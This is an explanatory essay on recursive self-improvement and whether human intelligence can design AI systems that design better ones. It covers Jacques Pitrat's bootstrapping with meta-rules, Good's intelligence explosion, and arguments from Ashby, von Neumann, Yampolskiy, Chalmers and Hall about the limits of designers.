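# Can human intelligence design systems that design better systems, and why are rules that write rules hard to write?

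## What does the question ask, and what are rules that write rules?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system produces a better system, which then produces an even better one. The idea is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence (AI). Designing an AI program is intellectual work, so a program that is good enough at intellectual work should be able to do some of the designing. But people have to write the first such program, and some researchers, especially Jacques Pitrat in France, came to doubt that people are intelligent enough to do it without help from AI. Pitrat hoped to overcome this difficulty by writing programs that contain rules for producing other rules, and using each version to help him build the next.

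### Where the question came from

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program equal to a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing the adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes Turing's passage as an early root of the subject.

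Five years later McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and "improve themselves". In three sentences on self-improvement, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably do it, that some existing schemes for it deserved study, and that it could probably be studied in the abstract too. Elsewhere in the same list they wrote that the major obstacle to AI was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the speed or memory of computers. They did not connect this limit on human programming ability to their goal of a machine that improves itself.

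The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have a good enough machine, they can put it to work designing a better one. His more famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes this condition.

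By definition, an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everybody at every intellectual activity, including machine design. Two other claims need separate arguments. One is that the machine could design something better than itself, which even the best designer alive might fail to do. The other is that people can build the first such machine, since the argument starts with it already in existence. Good knew this. He held that designing the first one would require people to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he spent a good part of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meaning. He also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That nobody did is weak evidence about whether people can do it at all, but it is a reason to examine the starting assumption separately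 from the explosion that is supposed to follow.

### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether a machine can outdo its maker often have different feats in mind.

One way a system can do better than its designer is to beat the designer at a single task, which programs first did long ago. Porcheron (2020), a former doctoral student of Pitrat's, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero in the talk *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*. The program began with only the rules of the board game Go, played only against itself, and became the best player in the world. It is a counterexample to the claim that a program can never do better than the person who wrote it, but it does not design Go programs.

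Matching the designer's intelligence in every area is a much larger feat, but it need not lead to anything more intelligent. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observes that biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence all the time but is not an "extendible" method, because parents can't have cleverer children by reproducing better. Whether a machine of human intelligence leads to a more intelligent one depends on how people made it, and on whether they or the machine can extend that method. Prinz (2013), who rejects Chalmers's overall argument, identifies extendibility as the assumption behind its second premise, the step from AI to a superior form of AI.

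Designing a better machine is different again. A program might do this without being generally intelligent, and might do it once and then stop. Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites human-written code to run faster. If the program rewrites its own code, it may gain perhaps 20% in speed. When the faster version does the same, the gain may be 3%, and after a few more rounds it is zero (the percentages are illustrative). The gains run out because the rewritten program runs faster but has no new methods for speeding up code.

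Good imagined a series of ever better machines, made without human help. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems of this kind, in which each new version is better at making improvements than the last. In 2015 he knew of no working example, and he said the field's fundamental open problem was whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one.

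A long series of machines would not be enough for an intelligence explosion either. In Yampolskiy's account, Chalmers argues by induction that if each machine can make a slightly more capable one, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, the machines keep improving forever but the total gain never reaches 20 points. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats the hypothesis as having several parts: the intelligence of artificial agents grows, its growth accelerates, and the acceleration produces a break in human history. Machines could go on designing better machines without the acceleration or the break.

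Pitrat questioned how people could start such a series. AlphaGo Zero does not settle this, because mastering a game is a different task from designing systems that design better systems.

### Whose intelligence?

The phrase "human intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean what one person can do with an unaided mind, or what a society can do with writing, mathematical notation, division of labour and computers.

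How much the same brain can understand depends heavily on notation. In the first chapter of *Artificial Beings*, Pitrat puts the capacity of human working memory at around seven items. He illustrates the limit with a sentence about a mouse, a cat, a dog, a woman and a soldier, nested so that all the verbs come at the end. A listener cannot follow it, but anybody can follow the same facts in a different order, and a reader with a pencil could untangle even the nested version.

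Tools extend this further because people use them to make other tools. Engineers built the first computers, in the 1940s and 1950s, without help from computers. Now, Pitrat writes, designing a computer without wide use of computers would be unthinkable. He called this kind of sequence a bootstrap, a series of versions in which each one helps its human author build the next. Porcheron describes a small, exact case familiar to programmers, in which someone writes a compiler (a program that translates a programming language into instructions the machine can execute) in the language it is to translate. Nothing can translate this compiler yet, so the programmer first writes, in machine instructions, a compiler for a small part of the language, perhaps with one kind of loop and not another. The programmer then uses that part of the language to write a compiler for a larger part, and translates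 it with the first compiler. Repeating this step eventually produces a compiler for the whole language, written in that language. None of these compilers is intelligent, and a person decides on every step.

The strength of the claim "human intelligence is not enough" depends on what "human intelligence" means. If it means one unaided mind, the claim is true but not very interesting, because nobody designs a modern processor in their head. If it means a society with all its tools, the claim comes close to contradicting itself, since an AI program is also a tool that people have made. The claim is worth arguing about if "human intelligence" means people with notation, organisations and ordinary software, but without programs that take over part of the thinking in design. Pitrat's doubt applies roughly to this reading. The line between ordinary software and such programs is blurred, though,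 as a compiler already makes choices that programmers used to make by hand.

Yampolskiy uses the term "indirect recursive improvement" for human scientists writing better and better AI software with better and better software tools. He does not count this as self-improvement because the scientists themselves stay the same.

Good's definition looks a little different in this light. His ultraintelligent machine surpasses "any man however clever", which is to say any individual. But individuals do not design computers. A machine that out-designed every single engineer might still be a worse designer than the whole profession with its software and its libraries, and then it would add to the profession's work without replacing it. (Many copies of such a machine, working together, might be another matter.)

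### Rules, and rules about rules

A rule here is an instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", stored as data that a program can read. A commuter might have two rules for getting to work: "if it is raining, take the bus" and "if it is before eight, cycle". Both are heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but aren't guaranteed to. On a rainy morning at half past seven, both rules apply and they conflict.

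The commuter might settle it with another rule: "if two travel rules both apply, follow the one that has made me late less often". This rule is about other rules rather than rain or bicycles, which makes it a meta-rule. To use it, the commuter needs a record of how well each travel rule has worked. That record is metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge.

Now suppose the commuter adopts this instruction: "if a travel rule has made me late three times, find something that was true on those three days and on no other day, and write a new rule telling me to do something else whenever it is true". The bus has been late three times, each time on a market day, so the commuter writes a new rule, "if it is raining and it is market day, cycle". The instruction is a rule-writing rule, a kind of meta-rule that produces new rules. It can also produce bad ones. If the commuter happened to wear brown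 shoes on those three days and on no others, it could just as easily produce a rule about brown shoes.

The levels look much the same in a program. Porcheron starts with the fact that Russell is a logician and the rule that if x is a logician, then x is odd. He then gives two meta-rules. A rule with fewer conditions than another is easier to evaluate, and a rule with fewer conclusions is less interesting to evaluate. If a rule has both fewer conditions and fewer conclusions, something has to decide which meta-rule matters more. That would be a rule about meta-rules, and the idea itself sets no limit on the number of levels.

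Porcheron also gives an example of a heuristic that leads to a new concept, taken from AM and EURISKO, programs by the American researcher Douglas Lenat that searched for new concepts and new heuristics. The heuristic is that if a concept rests on a set, one should study the cases where the set is very small or very large. Applying it to the set of divisors of a whole number means looking for numbers with very few divisors, which leads to the primes. The output here is a new concept. Producing a new rule, which then has to work alongside all the others, is a further step.

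In a 1979 reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quoted by Porcheron, Pitrat explained why rules should be stored as data instead of written into the program. An intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge, and if all of it were built in, the program would be too large for anyone to correct or change. It is better to supply the knowledge as separate pieces, in no particular order, so that people can easily add and remove them. But then the program has to work out which piece to use when, and for that it needs knowledge about using knowledge. Pitrat also argued that programs will have to discover knowledge for themselves, because experts cannot list what they know. Much of it is unconscious and comes to mind only when they face a problem that requires it. To discover knowledge, programs will need knowledge about how to find it.

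American researchers were working with the same idea. *Meta-Level Knowledge*, by Davis and Buchanan, describes how they built it into TEIRESIAS, a program that helped transfer an expert's knowledge into a computer. Davis's 1980 memo *Meta-Rules* treats meta-rules as a way to control how the program uses its other rules. His meta-rules chose between existing rules, which is a more modest job than writing new ones.

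A reflective system is a program that can examine its own rules or code and change parts of them. *Speaking about and Acting upon Oneself* (1996) describes one called MACISTE, which has two functions for handling knowledge, MATCH and CREATE. The knowledge that translates these functions into working code also uses MATCH and CREATE. This makes the program's methods for handling knowledge part of the knowledge it handles, so a better way of translating rules can also improve the translator. A reflective system can also change itself for the worse.

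### Three claims

Pitrat's position contains three claims, and they can fail separately.

According to Sabah's *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* (2022), Pitrat thought AI was the hardest problem people have ever attacked, and perhaps one they are not intelligent enough to solve on their own. A system that people wrote by hand with ordinary tools, and that then went on improving itself, would prove him wrong. Proving him right is harder, since any failure so far might only mean that people need more time.

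Rule-writing rules can only be found by trial and error. Pitrat held that nobody can foresee everything an AI program will need to give excellent results, so its author has to run it, watch it and modify it. The word "only" makes this claim stronger than Pitrat's. One good rule-writing rule derived from theory that worked without long correction would count against it.

Accumulated metaknowledge makes the work easier. In a 1995 article quoted by Porcheron, Pitrat expected progress to be slow at first and each advance to speed up later ones. Yampolskiy expects the opposite pattern in ordinary self-improving software, with easy gains first and rarer, smaller ones later. Of the three claims, the bootstrap depends most on the claim that the work gets easier. If people need help from AI, and each improvement leaves the next one as hard as before or harder, the help never grows large enough to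 matter.

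## Why did some AI researchers doubt that human intelligence is enough?

Pitrat explained his doubts about human intelligence in the first chapter of *Artificial Beings*, his 2009 book about CAIA, a program he built to do part of an AI researcher's work. He wrote that AI was developing slowly. The human brain evolved to help hunters and gatherers survive and raise children, its working memory holds about seven items, and people can neither observe its workings nor add parts to it. He had "come to doubt whether human intelligence alone could ever realize such a difficult task". People would need help, and he thought only AI could be intelligent enough to give it.

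Pitrat brings up the limits of the brain to explain why he does not make his programs imitate people. A few pages later, he doubts that human intelligence is enough, but the only evidence he gives there is AI's slow progress. The chapter does not quite join these points into one argument, though the brain's limits would help to explain the slow progress and make his doubt much more convincing.

Pitrat called it "certainly possible" for machines to be more intelligent than people, in the same sentence in which he doubted that human intelligence is enough. *Introduction (FR)* (Baron and Grandbastien, 2022), which opens a journal issue in his memory, describes his whole career as an attempt to build general systems that would exceed human intelligence. When Dreyfus argued that there are limits to what computers can do, Pitrat replied that nobody could show that the human mind does not have the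 same limits. But Porcheron writes that Pitrat fully agreed with Dreyfus that the methods AI researchers were using in the 1970s would fail.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, also said on his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that machines can certainly think, because people are machines and people think. But he thought whether people can build such machines was a very different question. "Maybe we're just not smart enough to build stuff like us," he said.

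### Was AI slow because people are limited?

Pitrat began CAIA in 1985, so he was reacting to the slow progress of AI's first thirty years. That slowness is weak evidence of a limit on human intelligence, because a field can move slowly for many reasons.

Pitrat does not seem to have worried about the obvious obstacle, scarce computing power. He ran CAIA on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory and wrote that most AI research needs nothing exceptional. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy argued that even the computers of about 1977 were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought programs had plenty of speed and memory but lacked intellectual mechanisms that their designers did not understand well enough to program. For example, programs played Go very badly despite considerable effort, and McCarthy blamed this on a poor understanding of how players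 divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact.

Ten years later AlphaGo Zero mastered Go, although its makers had not first worked out how people divide up a position. A 1977 computer could not feasibly have played the enormous number of practice games it needed. McCarthy may still be right in principle, since a clever program for a 1977 machine may exist that nobody has found, but the method people did find needed faster computers. McCarthy also wrote in 2007 that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading, which is not true of today's language models. A shortage of computing power probably caused some of the slowness that Pitrat noticed, and progress in AI sped up as the shortage eased.

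Research institutions may have slowed progress too. Baron and Grandbastien report Pitrat's view that a system like CAIA requires a researcher to spend at least half their time on it for many years, which is hardly compatible with a career in public research. Jean-Luc Dormoy wrote his thesis in the group that Pitrat ran with Jean-Louis Laurière, then worked for the electricity company EDF. In *La collaboration d’EDF avec l’équipe Pitrat, des années 1980 à 2000* (2022), he complains that there is funding for small questions but very little for big ones. He also recalls that his training had prepared him to do science with tools developed over centuries, but when he joined AI in the 1980s, the field was new and had no such tools.

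Perhaps AI just takes a long time. In an essay on his website, Brooks writes that some things need a lot of new technology, time for ideas to develop and many first-rate contributors. He suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. That estimate looks long today, but if it were right, we would expect fifty years of slow progress even if people eventually succeed.

### A brain that evolved for other work

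Pitrat argued that humans did not evolve to prove theorems or manage large organisations. Our mathematical ability is a by-product of abilities that served other purposes, so it is unlikely to be the best possible.

The evolutionary argument is a good reason to think that intelligence can exceed the human level, and so that more intelligent machines are possible. But it doesn't show that people are unable to design such machines, so it doesn't justify Pitrat's doubt by itself. Human intelligence may be good enough for that task without being the best possible. People have proved many theorems, for example, although their ancestors didn't need to prove theorems to survive.

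Brooks makes a more specific argument in the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He says the usual idea of computation suits the mind of a hunter-gatherer, who thinks of things as staying in place until somebody changes them. To go beyond metaphors of this kind, people have to invent tools such as calculus, which can do things that unaided reasoning can't. He thinks quantum mechanics has caused trouble for a century because people keep looking for a physical picture of it. He suspects that computation may be the wrong metaphor for intelligence, in which case researchers could be clever enough and still keep trying the wrong sort of idea. But calculus is also an encouraging example, because its inventors had the same evolved brains as everybody else.

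### Seven items at a time

Pitrat's nested sentence about the mouse and the soldier is hard to follow because five nouns come first and four verbs pile up at the end. The listener has to remember the nouns and then match them with the verbs in reverse order. (There is no verb left over for the mouse, so strictly speaking this isn't a sentence at all. That is easy to miss, which rather supports Pitrat.)

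Reordering the facts helps because each verb then comes right after its subject, which leaves very little to remember. Programmers do something similar when they divide a program into modules. Someone using a module that sorts lists needs to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how the sorting works. However long its code is, the module takes up only one item in the programmer's memory. A group can then divide up the modules so that nobody has to keep the whole program in mind.

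The trick works only if the program can be divided into parts that have little to do with each other. Suppose a program has thirty parts. If each part affects only two others, a programmer can work on it while keeping those two in mind. If each part affects all the others, there are 435 pairs to consider, and changing any one part means thinking about the other twenty-nine. Adding people helps much less in this case, because each of them needs to know what all the others are doing.

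Pitrat had some sympathy for the idea that intelligence is like this. He wrote that "intelligence is a whole", and that studying how to implement a few aspects of it is not enough. He also thought that only the author of a large program can describe it accurately, because anyone else reading its hundreds of thousands of instructions may misinterpret them. If he was right, a larger team gains less understanding than one might hope. He did divide up his own system, though. *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008) describes CAIA as five agents, including one that solves problems, one that monitors the solver and one that chooses what to do next. Teams also maintain operating systems that no single member could describe in full.

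Modules and teams avoid much of the problem of limited working memory, but it is hard to know how much. Pitrat observes that because everybody has the same small working memory, people avoid putting each other in situations that need a larger one, and do not notice what they are missing. People have written by hand only programs that they could divide into manageable parts. There may be better designs for an intelligent program that can't be divided this way, which nobody would have written. Because of this possibility, past successes in engineering are not conclusive evidence that working memory doesn't matter.

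### Not being able to look inside

Pitrat thought people would not get far trying to write an intelligent program by working out how they themselves think, because they have no access to the processes in their own brains, and the most interesting processes in a scientist's work are unconscious. Marvin Minsky made a similar complaint in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, where he said we should be annoyed by how little we know about how we get ideas, including ordinary ones.

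People also find it hard to change how they think. Pitrat knew that cars drive on the left in England, but he had to be careful crossing the street there for several days before it became automatic, and readjusting at home took almost as long. A programmer can swap "left" and "right" in a program and its behaviour changes immediately. A program can also gain a whole module for a new subject, but a mathematician can't add several billion neurons organised for mathematics.

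The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised a more general worry in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), that our brains may be too weak to understand themselves. If so, a stronger brain might be able to understand ours. Congdon (2025), in *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop*, quotes a broader remark by Hofstadter, that our very nature prevents us from fully understanding it. That sounds more like a limit on any mind that studies itself, whereas Pitrat's doubt was only about people.

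Building an intelligent machine may not require understanding the brain. Pitrat was not trying to model the brain, and was willing to use methods no human could carry out. People have often built or bred things they did not understand. Farmers bred better animals long before anybody knew about genes, and AlphaGo Zero's makers did not have to know what it would learn about Go.

Still, Pitrat thought the main drawback of not imitating people was that someone writing a program by hand had no model to draw ideas from. A computer could do many things that no human scientist can do, but he found it hard to work out which of them would be useful. Human intelligence was the only general intelligence he knew to work, and he couldn't examine it.

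### Dormoy on programming and checking

Dormoy's *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, a set of slides for a memorial day in March 2020, claims that people are too limited to build artificial general intelligence alone. His argument is more about the work than about brains. He wrote that human limits are visible in problem solving and even more visible in programming. The slides are terse, and he may have been summarising Pitrat's view as much as giving his own.

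Human intelligence might not be enough because writing rules to solve a whole class of problems can be harder than solving one of them. A person solving a Sudoku puzzle has to find the right deductions for one grid, but a person programming a Sudoku solver has to explain how to find them for every grid, including grids nobody has seen yet, and won't be there to help when the explanation falls short.

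Programming exposes the limits of human intelligence, but it also lets people solve some problems that they could not solve themselves. McCarthy notes that chess programs reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding, and their designers did not have to be grandmasters. He regarded all this computation as a sign that the designers didn't understand the game well enough.

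Dormoy's comparison is more convincing for programs whose methods have to come from their designers, and Pitrat was mostly dealing with programs like that. His team met on the island of Berder in Brittany in September 2001, and his laboratory, LIP6, published the papers. Their introduction attributes most of the success of existing systems to their designers' intelligence, and gives this as a reason why MALICE, Pitrat's general problem solver, should become an AI researcher itself. A system that depends on its designer's intelligence cannot do much to help when the designer runs out of ideas.

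Dormoy similarly says of safety that people's limits are visible when they operate safe systems, and even more visible when they design them. He knew the difficulty from his work at EDF, where engineers installed an experimental program in the Bugey nuclear power station to explain to operators what was happening when many alarms went off. The engineers had to ask whether the program was correct and whether it matched the current state of the plant. The plant was also repeatedly modified in small ways, and they had to update the program to match each time.

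This matters for building AI because a designer who can't check a program can't tell whether a change has improved it. Dormoy suggested leaving verification until the system is running, and perhaps having it learn to verify. That might save people a lot of checking, but they would still have to decide whether to trust the result.

### Could only AI provide the help?

Suppose people do need help. Pitrat thought only AI could be intelligent enough to give it, but he was assuming that the helper has to be intelligent. Better programming languages, faster computers and long-term funding would also help.

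It is also odd to ask AI to help people build AI. Mind Matters (2018), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, raises the objection in a piece about the AI researcher François Chollet: if people cannot design an intelligence, why do they think they can design a machine that can? Pitrat would answer that nobody has to do it in one go. He started CAIA on a single family of problems, wrote them in a formal language so that it did not have to understand French or English, and did the work it couldn't do. Such a helper can be much less intelligent than its author, as long as it is better at some part of the work. In a passage quoted by Porcheron, Pitrat says that bootstrapping is useful whenever we think a job would be easier if we had already done it.

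McCarthy thought an AI system could bootstrap itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI, but that AI had not yet reached the level at which this could begin. Pitrat had by then been bootstrapping CAIA for more than twenty years. They disagreed less than it seems, because McCarthy was talking about a system that improves itself by its own thinking, while in Pitrat's bootstrap a person leads, decides when to make the next version and makes many of the changes. If McCarthy was right that there is a minimum level, people have to reach it before AI can do much for them, so the hardest step may be one they have to take with human intelligence. Pitrat hoped to start from a lower level by filling in the gaps himself. But he still needed a starting point, and according to Porcheron he always insisted that it was extremely difficult to find the smallest set of metaknowledge about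 learning that would start the process.

Pitrat's main example of successful bootstrapping, the design of new computers on older ones, shows that the method is not paradoxical. It is less clear that the example supports his claim about AI. For decades, most of the software that engineers used to draw, simulate and check circuits was not intelligent by Pitrat's standards, yet computers still became far more powerful. One could conclude that ordinary tools will be enough for AI too.

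Baron and Grandbastien mention an even simpler example that Pitrat liked, the hammer. People used the hammers they had to make better ones. If a hammer counts as help, people can't make a good hammer alone, and it is hardly surprising that they can't build AI alone. According to Mind Matters, Chollet thinks that most human intelligence takes effect through tools that civilisation provides. Brooks traces the habit of putting part of our thinking outside our bodies back to Neanderthals, who seem to have kept count by cutting notches in bones.

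If people may keep all these tools, Pitrat's claim is true only if an AI program could do some part of designing AI that people still can't. Modern computers depend on work that people could never do by hand, such as checking the connections between billions of transistors, but that is mostly because it would take too much time and patience. Engineers know how to check a connection, and the software does it faster. Pitrat was worried about a lack of knowledge, and wrote in his 1995 article that AI researchers want to tell the computer to behave intelligently but don't yet know very well how.

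The first computers were simple enough for people to design without computers, and they were immediately useful for calculation, including the calculations needed to design a computer. A first AI program might not have the same advantage. It has to be simple enough for people to write but also useful for finding ideas about AI. If it only does routine work, its author will have more time to think but will still have to come up with the ideas.

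## Can a designer make a better designer than itself?

Pitrat's doubt was about people, but other arguments apply to any designer, including an AI program. If one of them showed that no designer can make a better designer than itself, Pitrat's plan would fail too, because an AI helper would have the same limit as the person. The plan makes sense only if making a better designer is possible but too hard for people on their own.

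### Explaining something as complex as oneself

The economist Friedrich Hayek treated the mind as a system for classifying things in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He argued that such a system has to be more complex than anything it fully classifies, so no mind can fully explain one as complex as itself. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), a chapter on Hayek's psychology, people can give only an "explanation of the principle" for something so complex. For example, a meteorologist can explain how thunderstorms form without knowing where each raindrop will land.

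A designer may need to understand only the principle, just as AlphaGo Zero's makers didn't need to know what it would learn. Hayek's argument also applies to one classifying system at a time. He wrote that his subject needed someone equally competent as a psychologist, physiologist, logician, mathematician, physicist and philosopher, and he doubted that such a person existed, but a university employs specialists in all six fields. If an explainer only has to be more complex than the thing it explains, a university with a good library might be able to explain one brain, though not a system as complex as the university itself.

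Yampolskiy has a similar worry about self-improving software. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps any program complex enough to improve itself is also too complex to understand itself. A program that understands itself at first could also lose that ability as it becomes more complicated. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle. He also points out that a program with a complete model of itself would fill its memory with the model and have no room to record the results. Adding memory would not help, because the program would then have to model the new memory too.

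The memory problem rules out a complete running model of oneself, but improving something rarely requires one. A compiler can translate its own source code a piece at a time, and a programmer can speed up one module without thinking about the rest. The squirrel is more worrying, because a squirrel clearly can't work out how to build its equal, but this shows only that some minds can't do it.

### Getting out more than somebody put in

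Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that a program can't intentionally improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites its own code and then solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption.

The meaning of "can" changes halfway through the argument. A girl who can't swim today may be able to swim after a month of lessons, but nobody concludes that she could swim all along. If "can" covers everything a program will ever become able to do, then no program ever exceeds what it can do, but a program could still become much more capable by next year than it is now.

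Yampolskiy reports a result by Mahoney that is harder to dismiss. It concerns a program that receives nothing from outside and writes an improved version of itself, which writes another, and so on. The first version plus the instruction "run this for a million rounds" is enough to describe the millionth version. The only new information is the number of rounds, and writing down a number n takes about log₂ n binary digits. A million rounds therefore add only about 20 binary digits to the length of the program's shortest description. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

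But the length of the shortest description is a poor measure of ability. The rules of Go are short, and AlphaGo Zero's training procedure was short compared with everything it learned. Anyone with the original program and enough computing power could reproduce the champion by running it, so by Mahoney's measure the program learned almost nothing while mastering the game. Working out the consequences of what one already has can be very valuable, even if it adds no information in this sense.

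The result does apply to facts that nobody can work out by thinking. A program cut off from the world can't deduce the height of a particular mountain, or which of two drugs works better. If better designers need such facts, they have to get them from outside.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), had already given an answer that depends on outside information. In a 1952 paper, he asked whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that includes the paper, Ashby's broader question was whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. One traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that it can't. Ashby argued that it can if the designer arranges for it to use information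 from its own experience, in which case the real designer is the person together with the environment.

### Checkers, plumbers and random ideas

A well-known example is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote in the 1950s. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Samuel chose the features of a position that might matter. The program learned from play how much weight to give each one, and it eventually played better than he did.

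The program could outplay Samuel because nobody knew how to play checkers perfectly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener noted in his December 1959 lecture *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that checkers lacked a complete theory, unlike noughts and crosses. If Samuel had written a program for noughts and crosses, it could never have outplayed him once he knew the theory. Researchers have since solved checkers, so there is now a known limit to how well a program can play that game too.

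Like AlphaGo Zero, Samuel's checkers program played better than its designer, but it didn't design checkers programs. Samuel chose which features it would consider and how it would learn.

Ashby's 1956 paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, is about machines that solve problems their designers can't. He considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He compared this with something medieval engineers must often have said, that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. The stoker is also a good answer to a similar modern argument, mentioned by Yampolskiy, that a system can't produce extra intelligence for the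 same reason that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

Ashby proposed random variation as the source of new ideas. He thought ideas were easy to produce and the hard part was choosing among them. Suppose we record whether an air molecule turns left or right at each collision, and read the result as a binary code. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 73 binary digits, and Ashby calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce this sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce the sequences for all the false equations.

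Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If he knows two plumbers and picks one, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. A small choice by the designer can set off a much larger one by the machine. Ashby had built a device that worked like this, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and whenever the needles failed to settle in the middle, it tried new internal settings until they did. The settings came from about 300,000 random combinations, and he did not know in advance which would work.

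Ashby knew that such a search could take far too long. If a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred options for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and even a machine that tested a million every microsecond would need more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ years. But if the machine can choose each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second. He thought that social and economic problems could often be divided this way, at least partly. If intelligence is a whole, as Pitrat believed, the task of designing an intelligent program may be harder to divide.

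Ashby's amplifier might well produce a better designer, but only if people can also find a test for one. It is easy to see whether a needle is in the middle, and Ashby described his goals for society as conditions that a machine could check, such as fewer than ten violent crimes a week. It is harder to check whether one system is a better designer than another, because each would have to design something, which may itself be a designer, and somebody would have to judge the results. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and notes that nobody has a good test for intelligence above the human range. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. Engineers don't pick arbitrary programs, though, and can learn a lot by trying a program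 on examples.

### Evolution made designers

Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced people, who in some ways design better than evolution does because they can plan and copy one another's solutions. So evolution, unlike Samuel, made a better designer than itself. There may still be a barrier, but it can't be a law that makers are always at least as intelligent as what they make.

Chalmers uses this to argue that AI is possible. If evolution could produce human-level intelligence without foresight, then people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. He admits that this may not follow, because evolution might have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. It is hard to tell how lucky evolution was, because only a planet where it produced intelligence would have anyone to ask the question. Evolution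 also had billions of years, and nobody had to decide what counted as an improvement, because survival tested every variant.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post, is more sceptical about how much foresight helps. The author accepts that intelligence can plan, experiment and cross gaps that evolution can't, but argues that truly new ideas depend on luck in both cases. The author also asked why no learning program had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, has since done so without any human games to learn from, which suggests that blind variation plus a good test can achieve a lot when trials are easy to run. However, chess has a perfect test because the rules determine who has won.

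As organisms become more complex, there are more ways to change them, and almost all of the changes are useless. J. Storrs Hall remarks in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that by this reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it didn't, he infers that something keeps the search manageable as complexity grows. He thinks people could probably adapt the same technique for software if they knew what it was. Chalmers doubted that writing an AI program directly would succeed, but he did not rule out artificial evolution or machine learning.

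### Is there a threshold?

If only some makers can build something better than themselves, there may be a threshold above which this becomes possible. John von Neumann, the mathematician who developed much of the early theory of computing, thought there was one for machines that build machines. Yampolskiy quotes his claim that there is a critical size "below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that machines build only simpler ones. Above that size, von Neumann wrote, each machine can build machines more complex than itself if things are properly arranged.

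Most factories seem to be below the threshold, since they make things much simpler than a factory. Von Neumann's solution was a machine that builds whatever a description specifies, then copies the description and gives the copy to the new machine. If the description is of the machine itself, the result is a second machine that can do the same. The machine can also build something more complicated than itself from a description, without having to understand that description.

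Living cells reproduce themselves in roughly this way. But von Neumann's threshold concerns construction, and making a better machine also requires a better description. Bacteria reproduce without designing their offspring, and in evolution new descriptions come from copying errors and selection.

Hall asks whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this universality. He also asks whether people have reached it. Even if the threshold exists, people might be able to build their equals but nothing better, as with biological reproduction. A faster machine wouldn't necessarily be above the threshold either, because it might only reach the same conclusions sooner.

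One of Hall's reasons for doubt is that chimpanzees can learn but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People may have a similar limit that they can't see. He also considers the argument that every usable learner has limited scope, because any learner has to favour some explanations before it has much evidence. A learner with strong biases learns quickly when they suit the problem but gets stuck when they don't, while one with weak biases can learn anything in principle but takes far too long.

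Hall thinks his most convincing reply is the scientific community. A single scientist forgets things, gets set in their ways and dies, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. It has often led people to accept ideas that their brains find unnatural, such as that the solid ground is spinning through space. When one stubborn scientist refuses to consider an approach, others can try it. Hall argues that if people can build one AI with human intelligence, they can build a community of them, and the community will be universal.

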